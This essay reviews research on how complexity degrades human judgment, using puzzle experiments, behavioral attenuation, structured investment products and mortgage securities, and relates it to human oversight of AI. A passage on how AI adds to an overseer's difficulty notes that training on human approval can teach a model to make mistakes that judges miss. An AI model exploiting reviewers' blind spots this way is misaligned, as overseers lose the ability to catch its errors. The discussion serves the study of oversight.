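# Human judgment in complex environments and the oversight of AI

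## Why complexity matters for people who oversee AI

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, an established criterion or the law calls for action. The paper measures the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the frequency and severity of harm. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems.

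This kind of oversight fails easily. Overseers overlook wrong outputs, notice them but intervene badly, or introduce errors of their own. Some organisations make a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, which Gaube and colleagues describe as an illusion of human control.

Such failures become more likely as systems grow more complicated, because the people supervising them make more mistakes. AI can make an overseer's environment larger, faster and less familiar all at once. How much worse will the overseer's decisions become, and can a better oversight design make up for the loss? Oversight design here means the arrangement of tasks, information, tools and automatic limits within which the overseer works.

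### Measuring an overseer's decisions

An overseer is a person responsible for judging a system's output or actions and for stopping or correcting them. Examples include a radiologist who reviews an AI tool's reading of a scan and a programmer who approves an AI system's proposed changes to a company's software. Decision quality is how often an overseer decides correctly, measured against an answer that is known or later becomes known. Without that answer, one can still measure how fast overseers work or how much they agree, but overseers who work quickly and agree can still be wrong.

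A single score also leaves out a lot of information. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 items, of which 10 are faulty. The reviewer catches half of the faulty items and wrongly flags 2 percent of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty items | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Sound items | about 20 | about 970 | 990 |
| All items | about 25 | about 975 | 1,000 |

The catch rate, the share of real faults that an overseer detects, is 50 percent here. The reviewer also raised 20 false alarms, which are objections to sound items. These outnumber the justified objections by four to one, so a colleague who has to act on the reviewer's flags will soon learn to doubt them. The reviewer still decided correctly on 97.5 percent of the items, but somebody who approved everything without looking would have scored 99 percent. When faults are rare, an inattentive reviewer can score higher on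 overall accuracy than an attentive one, so it is better to look at the catch rate and the false alarms separately. It is also harder to stay attentive when faults are rare. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), raises this problem for people who audit AI systems and see a stream of cases that are nearly all fine.

Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. A reviewer who feels 90 percent sure of each of 200 verdicts is well calibrated if about 180 of them are right. If only about 120 are right, the reviewer is too confident to know when to ask for help.

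Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests even when other evidence contradicts it. A radiologist with this bias can see bleeding on a scan and still sign the tool's report that there is none. In the example above, a reviewer who deferred in this way to a system that always reported success would catch fewer faults but also raise fewer false alarms, and the overall score would go up.

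### Three kinds of complexity

"Complex" can mean that a task has many parts, that its description is hard to follow, or that it takes a long time to do. In *Measuring Regulatory Complexity*, Colliard and Georg (2022) separated these meanings for financial regulation by treating a regulation as an algorithm, a sequence of instructions that starts from a regulated entity such as a bank and ends in an action such as "pass" or "fail". The underlying problem is the mapping from banks to actions. Many texts can implement the same mapping, and a supervisor has to apply the chosen text to a particular bank.

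Problem complexity is the number of distinct rules, parts or cases in a task. It depends only on *f*, not on the wording. Psychological complexity is how hard a text, display or product is for a person to understand. It varies with the wording, but part of it comes from the problem itself, since even a good writer cannot make forty rules as easy to understand as one. Computational complexity is how much work it takes to apply a rule or check a result in a given case, so it can vary with both the text and the case. Colliard and Georg give the example of a regulation that exempts small banks from most of its rules. The text may be hard to understand and take a lot of work to apply to a large bank, but very little to apply to a small one.

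A swimming pool might have the rule "Children under eight must come with an adult." Here are three ways to make it more complex:

- "Children under eight must come with an adult, children under four need an adult each, and on Sundays the age limit is ten." Every clause is plain, but the attendant now has several rules to apply. Problem complexity has risen.
- "No person who has not attained the age of eight years shall enter save in the company of one who is not a minor." The same children get in as before. Only the psychological complexity has risen.
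- "Children less than 2,922 days old must come with an adult." That is eight years, so again the same children get in, and the sentence is short and clear. But the attendant needs a date of birth and a calculator for any child who looks about eight, and neither for a teenager. The rise is in computational complexity.

Better wording helps the attendant with the second version, and a calculator helps with the third, but neither reduces the number of rules in the first. Similarly, a readable summary of a very large piece of software is easier for an overseer of AI to understand than the software itself, but the software still has as many parts as before, and any of them can contain a fault. Length is a poor guide to complexity. Colliard and Georg had people compute a bank's capital measure under rules of varying complexity, and they required a good measure of complexity to predict errors better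 than length alone.

### Puzzles of graded difficulty

Studying how complexity affects decision quality requires tasks with a right answer and a difficulty that does not depend on who attempts them, such as the knapsack problem. A person sees a set of items, each with a value and a weight, and must find the most valuable selection that stays under a weight limit. Computer scientists know of no method that solves every such problem efficiently as the number of items grows. The review *Uncertainty and computational complexity* gives a reason to expect that people will struggle too, because people with limited time and memory should be able to solve only problems whose demands fall within those limits. Whether this is true is an open empirical question, because nobody has a formal description of how the brain computes.

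In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave 20 volunteers eight knapsack problems, with two attempts at each and four minutes per attempt. The screen added up the values and weights. Volunteers earned up to $4 per attempt, in proportion to the value they reached. The volunteers found the best selection in 37.4 percent of attempts, ranging from 2.7 percent on the hardest problem to 74.4 percent on the easiest.

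Much of that spread followed a measure called Sahni-*k*. A simple way to fill a knapsack is to take the items in order of value per unit of weight until nothing more fits. On some problems, this gives the best selection. On others, it does so only after a person has picked one or more items by trying out combinations. Sahni-*k* is the smallest number of items that a person has to pick this way. People succeeded less often as Sahni-*k* rose, probably because they had to keep more items in mind at once. Twenty participants is a small sample, but an earlier experiment had found the same relation with 124 people and the same eight problems.

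The same volunteers did very well when measured by the value of their selections, which averaged 97.4 percent of the best possible, compared with 85.3 percent for a knapsack filled at random. Which measure matters depends on the work. A delivery schedule that is 97 percent as good as the best one is fine, but one security hole can leave a program open to attack even if a thousand other lines are correct.

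Participants seldom removed a wrong item that they had put in early, and their first full knapsack largely determined how close their final one came to the best. Of those who found the best selection on the first attempt, 31.2 percent missed it on the second. Murawski and Bossaerts infer that participants mostly did not know they had found it. That inference seems too strong, since more than two thirds found it again and some of the others may have forgotten what they chose, but the result suggests that a correct answer can feel much like a nearly correct one.

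Overseers more often have to say yes or no than to find the best of many options. *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance* (Franco, Doroc and colleagues, 2022) compared people's performance on three yes-or-no puzzles. One asked whether some selection of six items could reach a target value within a weight limit, another whether a route through 20 cities could stay within a given length, and a third whether some setting of switches could light every bulb on the screen. Average accuracy was 83, 85 and 87 percent respectively. The differences between cases are more informative than these averages, because the researchers chose the sizes and time limits of the route and switch puzzles to avoid making them too easy or too hard. People did worst on cases near the point where a randomly drawn puzzle is about as likely to have a solution as not, and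 better where the demands were clearly easy or clearly impossible to meet. On the route and switch puzzles, where people could decide how long to work, they spent more time on the hard cases and still got more of them wrong. They also spent more time on the switch puzzle when it had more conditions, but adding conditions did not by itself significantly affect accuracy.

Yes and no answers have to be checked in different ways. In *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity*, Franco, Bossaerts and Murawski (2024) gave each of 20 people 56 knapsack questions in a brain scanner. Each question asked whether any selection of items could reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit. Participants answered 78 percent correctly and did worse on the complex questions. Producing one selection that works confirms a yes, but confirming a no requires ruling out every selection.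 Participants were about as accurate when the correct answer was yes as when it was no, so the difference lies in how easily anyone can verify the answer afterwards. Oversight has the same asymmetry, because one failing example proves that a piece of work is faulty, while approving it means claiming that it has no serious fault anywhere.

Complexity has a similar effect on decisions about money. In *Choice Set Complexity*, Scholl (2022) used twelve real funds that tracked the same American share index but charged different fees. Each participant received one of 792 possible menus of five funds, and the right decision was always to put everything into the cheapest. On the simplest menus, the cheapest fund also displayed the highest past return. On the most complex ones, people had to choose between low fees and a high displayed return, although the displayed return depended only on the fund's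 start date. Moving from the simplest to the most complex menus raised the fees that people accepted by 16 to 20 percentage points, relative to what their menu offered. The study covered nearly 7,000 completed tasks, and people who took part a second time showed no sign of learning. The effect was smaller but still present among the 6.5 percent who knew most about mutual funds. A correct rule of thumb, that lower fees bring higher returns, also seemed to protect people, which is encouraging for anyone who designs such decisions and cannot make every overseer an expert.

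### Behavioral attenuation

People make more errors on harder problems. Economists have found that many of these errors follow a pattern they call behavioral attenuation, in which people respond too weakly to the facts that should determine their decision.

In *Behavioral Attenuation*, Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2025) ran 30 main experiments and a few follow-ups, with 8,200 participants and 89,000 decisions in all. The tasks included saving, working for a wage, estimating taxes, forecasting, voting and sharing money with strangers. In each task, the researchers varied one relevant fact, usually over eleven rounds, and measured how much decisions changed in response. After each decision, participants stated how likely it was that they had missed their best choice.

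In 28 of the 30 experiments, the more people doubted a decision, the less it responded to the relevant fact. As stated doubt rose from zero to 50 percent, responsiveness fell by 33 percent on average. People responded less than they should have in all eight experiments that had objectively correct answers.

Only a small part of the result arises because weaker or less attentive participants have more doubt. When the researchers replaced the doubt about each decision with each person's average doubt, the 33 percent shrank to about 9. Doubt also depended on the problem. It was close to zero where the answer was obvious, such as how much to work for a wage of zero, and it grew with distance from such easy points, while responsiveness dropped. The intuition, as Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2024) explain in the earlier working-paper version, is that a person who does not know how to work out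 the best choice also does not know how that choice should change with the facts, and so treats different cases as more alike than they are.

Their model puts this in one line:

average decision = λ × best decision + (1 − λ) × default decision

The default is what the person would decide before looking at the particular case. The weight λ, which lies between 0 and 1, equals σ₀² / (σₐ² + σ₀²), where σₐ² is the noise in the person's reasoning about the case and σ₀² is the uncertainty around the default. Harder problems make the reasoning noisier, which lowers λ and moves the decision closer to the default.

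The model predicts that an overseer's verdicts will vary too little with the quality of the work. Suppose a reviewer scores work from 0 to 100, approves anything above 50, and starts from a default of 70 because most of the work is good. One item deserves a 20 and another a 90. If λ is one half, the reviewer scores them 45 and 80 and still rejects the bad item. If the work becomes harder to judge and λ falls to one quarter, the scores are 57.5 and 75, and both items pass. At that same λ, a suspicious reviewer with a default of 30 would give the good item a 45 and wrongly reject it. The reviewer's catch rate and false alarms would then depend more on the default than on the work.

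*Imprecision Attenuates Updating*, a theoretical paper on when imprecise thinking weakens people's responses, finds that a more precise prior expectation weakens these responses further and lowers the value of new information. An AI system that has worked well for months gives its overseer a precise expectation of good work, and the overseer may then respond less to a rare fault. This could produce something much like automation bias, even in a person who has no especially high regard for machines.

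None of these experiments involved overseers, and applying findings about savings decisions to software review is a large extrapolation. Most tasks depended on a single number, whereas real work presents many facts at once and the overseer must also decide which to look at. The experiments also do not address how people can be too sensitive to things that hardly matter, such as the way someone frames a question. *Huge If True* (2026) reports that in reactions to company earnings, uncertainty about what the news meant for a firm's value lowered sensitivity overall but raised it for small surprises. By the same logic, an unsure overseer might overreact to trivial deviations and underreact to grave ones.

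Obvious remedies had little effect. Enke and colleagues raised the incentives tenfold in five of the tasks and saw no meaningful change, and asking people to compare several cases side by side gave mixed results. People's doubts about their own answers may be more useful. In the tasks with correct answers, doubt correlated with the size of people's mistakes at 0.31 for individual decisions and 0.68 between versions of a problem. So people were fairly good at sensing which problems were hard, but less good at sensing which of their own answers were wrong. UK AISI asks whether developers could use this by giving more weight to human raters' confident judgments. Given these correlations, that might work better for identifying difficult kinds of task than for identifying individual bad judgments.

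### How AI adds to the difficulty

AI can add complexity to an overseer's work in four ways. It can increase the amount of work to review, leaving less time for each item, as when it writes code faster than anyone can read it. It can act so fast that its actions take effect before a person has judged them. It can make unfamiliar kinds of errors, for which long experience with human mistakes prepares reviewers poorly. And it can lead to selection for approval, in which developers or users keep the work that reviewers accept, so the remaining errors are those that reviewers tend to miss.

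Selection for approval can happen without anyone intending it. In the example of the 1,000 items, the five faults that remain after the review are the ones this reviewer failed to see, and a second reviewer with the same training and habits would probably catch fewer than half of them. Training a model can make this selection much stronger. UK AISI describes how developers use human judgments of a model's output to improve the model, even where the model knows more about the task than the judges do, and where judges cannot tell from reading a program whether it will run. If the judges reliably prefer a certain kind of mistake to the correct answer, training can teach the model to make that mistake. The institute therefore wants research on scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people judge AI work they could not judge unaided.

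Laboratory experiments cannot settle how large these effects are among experienced people with tools, colleagues and something to lose, so the following cases come from real work or settings close to it. Four concern finance and industry: structured investments that banks sold to households, mortgage securities that professionals misjudged, the rules for bank capital, and a refinery control room where operators faced more alarms than they could read. These cases are old enough for the outcomes to be known, and they cover laypeople and experts making both slow and very fast decisions. The other four concern people who approve the actions of coding agents, judge AI answers with the help of AI, direct research that AI carries out, or rely on a computer to check a proof. Gaube and colleagues point out that researchers in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production have studied similar questions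 for decades, but that the scale and opacity of present AI systems, and their ability to act over many steps, create new ones. The newer cases are therefore needed to find out how much still applies from the older ones, which have better records of what went wrong.

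## Structured investment products sold to households

A retail structured product is an investment whose return follows a formula that the bank sets in advance, usually based on a share index. Its buyers must judge something that someone else designed and understands better, much as an overseer of AI does. The formula is in writing and the return eventually becomes known, so researchers can compare a product's complexity with how well its buyers did.

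### One product in three markets

Célérier and Vallée (2016), in *Catering to investors through product complexity*, give the example of Fixeo, which the French bank Crédit Agricole sold in 2010. Its return depended on the Euro Stoxx 50, an index of large companies in the euro area. If the index was at or above its starting level after 18 months, the product ended and paid back 112 percent of the investment. Otherwise it ran for three years, then paid 124 percent if the index had recovered to its starting level, or 100 percent if the index was down by no more than 40 percent. If the index was down by more, the buyer's loss matched the index's full fall.

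Both of the gains come to 8 percent a year. This is the headline rate, the yearly return in the best case, and banks put it at the centre of their marketing. Here is what happens to €1,000 in three different markets:

| Index | Fixeo pays | The index itself, before dividends |
|---|---|---|
| Up 30 percent after 18 months | €1,120 | €1,300 |
| Down 10 percent after 18 months, down 20 percent after three years | €1,000 | €800 |
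| Down 10 percent after 18 months, down 50 percent after three years | €500 | €500 |

The buyer gives up large gains in return for protection against moderate losses, but has no protection against large ones. Suppose the three outcomes have probabilities of 60, 25 and 15 percent. The average payment is then €997, slightly less than the buyer invested, even though the product pays 8 percent a year more often than not. These probabilities are invented, and they leave out the case where the index falls and then recovers. But a buyer needs estimates like these, which the formula does not include, to judge whether 8 percent is a good offer.

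### What extra features cost buyers

Célérier and Vallée collected about 55,000 payoff formulas from 16 European countries, from 2002 to 2010. A data company had already described every formula in English in the same style, so a program could use the descriptions to measure complexity in three ways. It counted each formula's features, such as an early end or a cap on gains, counted its scenarios by searching for words like "if" and "otherwise", and measured the length of its description. The first two measures come close to problem complexity, while length depends more on the wording. Fixeo has three features and four scenarios. The average product had 2.5 features, and the most complex had seven.

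Products with more features had higher headline rates, but they were more profitable for banks and did worse for buyers:

| | Difference for each extra feature, in percentage points a year | Products compared |
|---|---|---|
| Headline rate | +0.29 | 26,352 |
| Bank's hidden margin | +0.34 | 141 |
| Return the buyer later earned | −0.40 to −0.58 | 5,282 |

The last row shows a range because the paper's text gives 0.58 and its regression table gives 0.40. The hidden margin is the difference between a product's price and what it would cost the bank to secure the same payoff in the options market. It averaged 0.76 percent a year. Disclosed fees did not rise with complexity, so even a customer who compared fees carefully would not have noticed that the more complex products were more expensive.

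Complex products were also more likely to expose buyers to the loss of their whole investment, even when Célérier and Vallée did not count the features that create this risk toward complexity. The products with known results returned an average of 2 percent a year before disclosed fees, 1.7 percentage points less than a risk-free investment over the same period.

### What buyers expect

Buyers might have known what they were getting, so low returns do not show that they were confused. Hunt, Stewart and Zaliauskas (2015), in *Two plus two makes five?*, tested whether investors understood such products for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator. They showed 384 retail investors a selection from five invented structured deposits. These always return the original money plus a gain that depends on the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies. Most participants had owned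 structured products before. The simplest deposit paid half of any rise in the index over five years, and the most complicated added up ten half-yearly changes in the index, each limited to 7 percent in either direction.

People expected more from such deposits than their own forecasts of the share index implied, so optimism about shares does not fully explain their overestimates. The researchers asked each person to forecast the index and calculated what the deposits would return if that forecast was right. On average, the forecasts implied a return of 2.29 percent a year, but people expected 4.15 percent. They overestimated the return in 86 percent of cases, and they did so even for the simplest deposit.

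Most participants could apply the formulas. On most questions about what a deposit would pay at a given level of the index, between 65 and 80 percent answered correctly. Only 24 percent correctly answered a question about the most complicated deposit, about the share expected from guessing. Participants found it hard to combine many possible outcomes into one expected return. Their average expected return was between 4 and 4.3 percent for each of the five deposits, and those who were more optimistic about the index expected only slightly more from the deposits. This pattern looks like behavioral attenuation around a default that was too high.

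People who rated their own financial expertise above average were worse than others at connecting their index forecasts with the deposits' returns. Previous owners of structured products also made larger errors than people who had never owned one.

### Who lost and who gained in China

One complicated clause can cost investors a lot within days. In *Exploited by Complexity*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2021) studied the accounts of almost three million Chinese investors from 2014 to 2016. Many of them traded B funds, created when fund companies split an ordinary fund into A shares and B shares. The A shares earned fixed interest and the B shares took all the remaining gains and losses, so B shareholders in effect borrowed from A shareholders to invest more. Small investors had few other ways to borrow, and they were willing to pay more for a B share than the assets behind it were worth. This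 premium grew as the fund's borrowing grew relative to its B shareholders' own money.

The funds had a restructuring clause to protect the A shareholders. When the assets behind a B share fell below a threshold, usually 0.25 yuan, the fund company reduced the borrowing to its original proportion, and the premium disappeared. This happened to 52 funds during the market crash of 2015. On the day they crossed the threshold, the average B share had assets of 0.22 yuan behind it but cost about 0.44 yuan, so its holders were about to lose half of its market value.

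Trading continued for one more day after the trigger, although nothing could stop the restructuring by then. Anyone who understood the clause would have sold. Retail investors as a group had increased their holdings by more than 13 percent in the days before the trigger, and they bought another 3 percent on that last day. They lost over 400 million yuan from the restructurings themselves.

Before the trigger, the largest 1 percent of accounts had reduced their holdings by about 10 percent, while the other 99 percent had increased theirs by almost 20 percent. Over 2014 and 2015, the top 1 percent made about 500 million yuan on B funds and everyone else lost about as much. Gao and colleagues call this a wealth transfer, although they calculated it by comparing the groups' profits, not by tracing money between them. They attribute 45 percent of the transfer to the 21 trading days around the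 restructurings.

Investors learned to buy less before later restructurings, especially if they had already been through one. In Scholl's experiment with index funds, by contrast, people who took part twice showed no improvement. A sudden loss of half one's money is a much clearer lesson than a slightly high fee. Buyers of European structured products also get little chance to learn, because they often wait years to find out what a product has earned.

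### Experience and independent brokers in Brazil

*Product Complexity, Investor Experience, and Returns* (De Genaro, Liberti and colleagues, 2024) uses regulatory records of all structured products that banks issued in Brazil from 2016 and that matured by the end of 2019. It covers 43,223 products and about 150,900 buyers. Complex products earned about 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points a year less than simpler ones, after adjustments for the issuing bank, the underlying asset and the timing.

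Buyers who had already invested in shares or derivatives did about 0.5 points better on simple products and 1.6 points better on complex ones. Among buyers with similar experience, those who were wealthier or better educated did worse on complex products.

However, the experienced buyers may not have understood the formulas any better. Their additional advantage on complex products appeared only when they bought from independent brokers, who offer products from several banks, rather than directly from the issuing bank. They may have succeeded by choosing a seller who had already rejected the worst products. For overseers, too, knowing whose checks to rely on may be as useful as being able to do all the checking themselves. *Product Complexity, Investor Sophistication, and Returns*, the 2026 version by Liberti, Sturgess and De Genaro, is also a working paper, so these estimates could still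 change.

### Risk, taste or confusion

Economists have a more favourable explanation for complex products. Households differ in the risks they want to take, and a bank can add features to suit a particular kind of customer. Someone who accepts a low return in exchange for protection has not made a mistake.

The hidden margins count against this explanation because households pay them on top of the market price of protection, which option prices already include. This evidence is narrow, though, as all 141 products depended on the same index and most came from a single month. The explanation also requires some odd preferences. Savings banks, which mainly serve people on low and middle incomes, sold the most complex products on average, and Célérier and Vallée point out that these customers would need to have the most complicated risk preferences.

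Perusset and Rockinger (2025), in *Do Structured Products Improve Portfolio Performance?*, used past market data to test the effect of adding fairly priced products, with no margin, to a portfolio of 60 percent shares and 40 percent bonds. Returns generally fell, both before and after adjusting for risk. This was only one kind of portfolio, but the result suggests that these products do little for an investor who already has a sensible mix.

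In China, the gap between large and small investors nearly disappeared when the same people traded ordinary index funds. This suggests that complex products don't simply attract people who would do badly with any investment. The comparison is imperfect because B funds involved borrowing as well as complexity, and borrowing can make other mistakes worse. A taste for gambling might explain why someone would buy while a fund could still recover, but it doesn't explain the purchases on the last day before a restructuring, when the loss of the premium was certain.

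Risk and taste probably explain part of the low returns, but I don't see how they could plausibly explain the last-day purchases or the FCA results, in which people contradicted their own forecasts.

### Why sellers add features

The seller of a structured product decides how hard it is to evaluate, much as a researcher sets the difficulty of a laboratory puzzle, but the seller can earn more when buyers judge badly. Célérier and Vallée suggest that many buyers compare headline rates and give less attention to everything else. A bank that wants to advertise a higher rate has to recover the money by adding features to the product's formula that make the best case less likely or expose the buyer to larger losses.

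If this is right, products should become more complex when ordinary savings accounts pay little and a high rate stands out. When interest rates fell by one percentage point, the average product did gain 0.13 features, while headline rates fell by only about a third of a point. Swedroe's *How Banks Exploit Your Psychology* describes a similar finding by the economist Vokata, that issuers built high rates mainly from features that are hard to value.

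Complexity should also be greatest where buyers judge worst, but the evidence for this is more mixed. Compared with commercial banks, savings banks sold products with 0.24 more features, but private banks, which serve the wealthy, also sold products with 0.20 more. Only savings banks stood out in the number of scenarios. The Brazilian results fit the prediction better, because complex products did worst when banks with many customer complaints sold them directly.

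If a bank keeps the designs that sell well and drops the others, its range will fill up with products that look better than they are, even if the bank does not intend this. The bank is in effect selecting for customers' approval, and similar selection can occur when developers train AI on human approval. Complexity can also harm investors when the seller does not profit from it. Chinese brokers earned the same fee on every fund, and the restructuring clause had a legitimate purpose, but small investors still lost heavily.

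### Disclosure and caps on complexity

Training buyers is unlikely to be enough, because professionals have misjudged complicated securities too. Regulators have mostly tried to give buyers better information or keep the most complex products away from them.

At the end of their experiment, Hunt and colleagues tested whether information would reduce participants' overvaluation of structured deposits. Participants had valued the deposits as highly as a safe account paying 3.95 percent, although the best real accounts paid about 3 percent and the FCA's model predicted that the deposits would return about 2 percent. Some participants then saw the average return and probabilities from the model, which removed about a third of the overvaluation, while showing others what each deposit would pay at three levels of the index removed less than half as much.

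Telling people about the bank's margin made no significant difference. The technical appendix to *Two plus two makes five?* puts this margin at about 1.5 percent a year, a large part of what a buyer could hope to earn. But the margin was the same for all five deposits, so knowing it could not help anyone choose between them. The participants were also at the end of a long survey and had no financial reason to revise their answers carefully. Real customers have more at stake, but advertisements and a salesperson also compete for their attention.

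In August 2011, Belgium's regulator, the Financial Services and Markets Authority (FSMA), tried to cap complexity by starting a voluntary moratorium on selling "particularly complex" structured products to households. It published a list of the distributors that joined and could remove those that broke the rules. France had already limited products to three features if they put the buyer's capital at risk. The Belgian moratorium also covered products with capital protection, which most Belgian buyers chose, according to Risk.net's *Belgium's moratorium on retail structured products dissected*. Interviews for the FCA give some support for a low limit, since people began to struggle once a product combined more than two complex features.

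The moratorium clearly changed what banks sold. The trade publication SRP reported in *Belgium's watchdog banned 46 products in 2014 under moratorium* that the FSMA rejected 46 products that year. By 2019 the regulator rejected only 10 of the 35 new designs it examined, also according to SRP. Banks had probably learned which designs would pass, but they were also launching far fewer products, as Risk.net's *Q&A* with the regulator's policy adviser describes.

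Some of the complexity moved elsewhere. According to SRP, many of the 12 designs that the FSMA rejected in 2020 used indices that banks had created, so a simple formula could depend on a complicated index. A critic in GlobalCapital's *SFOA* objected that Belgians could still buy the forbidden products on foreign exchanges. The FSMA warned that a product could pass its test and still be risky.

A simple product can also be expensive. RegAlert's *Study on the costs of structured debt instruments* (2023) summarises the FSMA's analysis of 806 products from 2018 to 2022. Costs reduced the yield by 0.72 percent on average, and by more where the index was custom-made. These figures do not show whether the cap helped Belgian households earn more, because they include no comparison with similar households elsewhere. Unlike disclosure, a cap works even if buyers never read the documents.

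### Regulation in 2025 and 2026

After the crash, Chinese regulators stopped the issue of new structured funds and made it harder for small investors to buy existing ones. In *Asset Complexity and the Return Gap* (2024), Gao and colleagues recommend such barriers especially for products whose dangers have not yet shown up in past returns.

In December 2025 the European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed on a broader package, the Retail Investment Strategy, which the European Commission says will ensure that products offer value for money. It also adds a short "Product at a glance" section to the document that buyers receive, according to Linklaters' *EU Retail Investment Strategy*. The package tightens the rules on commissions that firms pay to distributors, but the new rules appear milder than those originally proposed, according to CMS's *EU Retail Investment Strategy*. The industry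 association EUSIPA (2025) had argued against judging a product's value by its assumed complexity.

The member states endorsed the final text in June 2026, according to Matheson's *The Retail Investment Strategy*. Linklaters did not expect formal adoption before the last quarter of 2026, and most of the changes would apply only from about the second quarter of 2029.

In Brazil, some structured products depended on the debt of a single company, Ambipar, which sought protection from its creditors in 2025. This risk had little to do with the number of features in the products. NeoFeed, a Brazilian business news site, reports that many buyers had believed their capital was protected, but that protection did not cover this kind of product. Brazil also changed its rules on which customers such products are suitable for.

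## Mortgage securities that professionals misjudged

A mortgage-backed security gives its owner part of the payments that borrowers make on a pool of home loans. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the buyers of American mortgage-backed securities were mostly large institutions. Unlike most households that buy structured products, these institutions had the time and training to analyse them. They bought huge amounts rated AAA, the safest grade from agencies such as Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, and many of these securities later defaulted.

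### Two loans and two layers

Banks turned risky loans into apparently safe securities by pooling the loans and dividing the pool into tranches, claims that absorb losses in a fixed order. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains the method with a very small pool.

A bank might hold two loans, each with a 10 percent chance of default. Each pays $1, or nothing if the borrower defaults. The bank sells two claims on the pair. The junior claim takes the first loss, so it fails if either borrower defaults, while the senior claim fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim has a 1 percent chance of failing (10 percent × 10 percent). If the borrowers always default together, perhaps because they work for the same company, that chance is 10 percent, the same as for a single loan.

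If defaults are independent, the junior claim has a 19 percent risk of failing, which makes it hard to sell. But the bank can pool the junior claims of two such pairs and issue a new senior claim that fails only if both fail. The new claim's risk is 19 percent × 19 percent, or about 3.6 percent. Banks sold securities of this kind as collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), although a CDO can also hold ordinary loans or bonds.

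Now suppose that the bank has misjudged the borrowers, and each loan really has a 20 percent chance of default:

| Chance of failure | Loans at 10 percent, independent | Loans at 20 percent, independent | Loans at 10 percent, all default together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior claim on two loans | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| Junior claim on two loans | 19% | 36% | 10% |
| Senior claim on two junior claims | 3.6% | 13% | 10% |

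The risk of each loan has doubled, but the risk of the first senior claim has quadrupled. The second-layer claim was supposed to be much safer than a loan, but at 13 percent it is riskier than the bank thought the loans were.

Buyers are slow to correct such an error through experience, because failures are rare either way. A buyer with ten unrelated senior claims has a 90 percent chance of seeing no failure if each claim has a 1 percent risk of failing, and a 66 percent chance if each has a 4 percent risk.

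### How small errors changed ratings

Rating agencies had to be very precise, because the ten investment-grade ratings, from AAA to BBB−, cover yearly default rates on company bonds of only 0.02 to 0.75 percent. Coval and colleagues simulated how an error would affect the ratings of more realistic securities. They created 40 pools of 100 bonds, each with a 5 percent chance of default within five years, and assumed investors would recover half their money after a default. Defaults had a correlation of 0.2 within a pool and were unrelated across pools.

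In each pool, a junior tranche absorbed losses up to 6 percent of the pool, a middle tranche absorbed the next 6 percent, and a senior tranche absorbed the rest. The senior tranche, 88 percent of the pool, earned an AAA rating. The researchers then combined the 40 middle tranches, which had only the lowest investment-grade rating, and divided them the same way. The new middle tranche also earned an AAA rating.

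| Bond's true chance of default | Senior tranche, first layer | Middle tranche, second layer | Senior tranche, second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent, as assumed | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| 7.5 percent | AAA | BBB range | AAA |
| 10 percent | A range | Below the scale | AAA |
| 12.5 percent | BBB range | Below the scale | B range |

A security's rating can fall sharply even when its expected payoff barely changes. When the chance of default doubled to 10 percent, the first-layer senior tranche lost only 0.01 percent of its expected payoff, but the second-layer middle tranche lost half. Underestimating how often defaults coincide was also costly, since raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.6 cut the expected payoff of that middle tranche by a quarter.

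Second layers had become common by the crisis. According to Moody's figures that Coval and colleagues cite, the share of CDOs that held other structured assets rose from 2.6 percent in 1998 to 55 percent in 2006. In 2007, Moody's downgraded 14 percent of the AAA tranches in CDOs backed by such assets. Of 30 AAA tranches that Merrill Lynch underwrote that year, 27 fell below investment grade.

First-layer mortgage securities did badly too. In *Complexity in Structured Finance* (2016), Ghent, Torous and Valkanov studied adjustable-rate securities issued between 1999 and 2007, mostly backed by loans to risky or poorly documented borrowers. By August 2013, 37 percent of the securities initially rated AAA had defaulted, as had 80 percent of those rated AA and 95 percent of those rated A or BBB. A security counted as defaulted if it lost any principal or its rating fell low enough to signal default,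 so investors did not necessarily lose everything.

### Complex deals did worse

If complexity contributed to these losses, complex deals should have done worse than simpler ones from the same year. A deal is a pool of loans and all the securities that depend on it. Ghent and colleagues measured a deal's complexity by combining five counts: loan groups, securities, total pages in the prospectus, pages describing the loans, and pages describing how payments are divided. The first two counts come close to measuring problem complexity. The average deal had 16 securities and a 147-page prospectus, and the most complex had 68 securities and almost 400 pages.

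Among AAA securities, an increase of one standard deviation in complexity was associated with a default rate 6.2 percentage points higher, or 17 percent more than the average. The published version of the paper (Ghent, Torous and Valkanov, 2019) gives 18 percent and also reports lower returns. The effect on lower-rated securities was small and statistically uncertain, but most of those defaulted anyway.

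Among securities with the same rating, those that paid more interest defaulted more often, so investors had noticed some of the risks that the rating agencies missed. But they overlooked the risks that came with complexity, and did not ask for extra interest on the more complex securities.

Even if banks put their worst loans into their most complex deals, that would explain little of the result for AAA securities, because adjusting for the share of loans that ended in foreclosure only reduced the difference from 6.2 to 6.1 points. Ghent and colleagues suggest that complicated payment rules let cash go to junior claims in the early years, while the loans were performing well, leaving less protection for the senior ones. The issuer usually owned the most junior claim.

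Dividing the loans in a deal into groups gave investors little real choice, because the groups within a deal were much more alike than those in different deals. This weakens another defense of complexity that an economist might offer, that it suits investors with different needs. Banks defend the features of household products in much the same way.

Commercial property loans show a similar pattern. In *Complexity and Loan Performance*, Furfine (2014) examined about 40,000 of them in 334 deals and found that, adjusting for later property prices, location and the institutions involved, loans in more complex deals performed worse. Neither the prices of the securities nor the share of risk that sellers kept reflected this. Furfine had reported in 2011 slides that investors even paid more for securities from deals with more tranches. Worse loan performance alone cannot show that investors suffered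 from the complexity, because a bank might reasonably use a more elaborate structure to protect them from weaker loans. The results of Ghent and colleagues are stronger evidence because they concern the securities that investors held.

### How complexity affects trading

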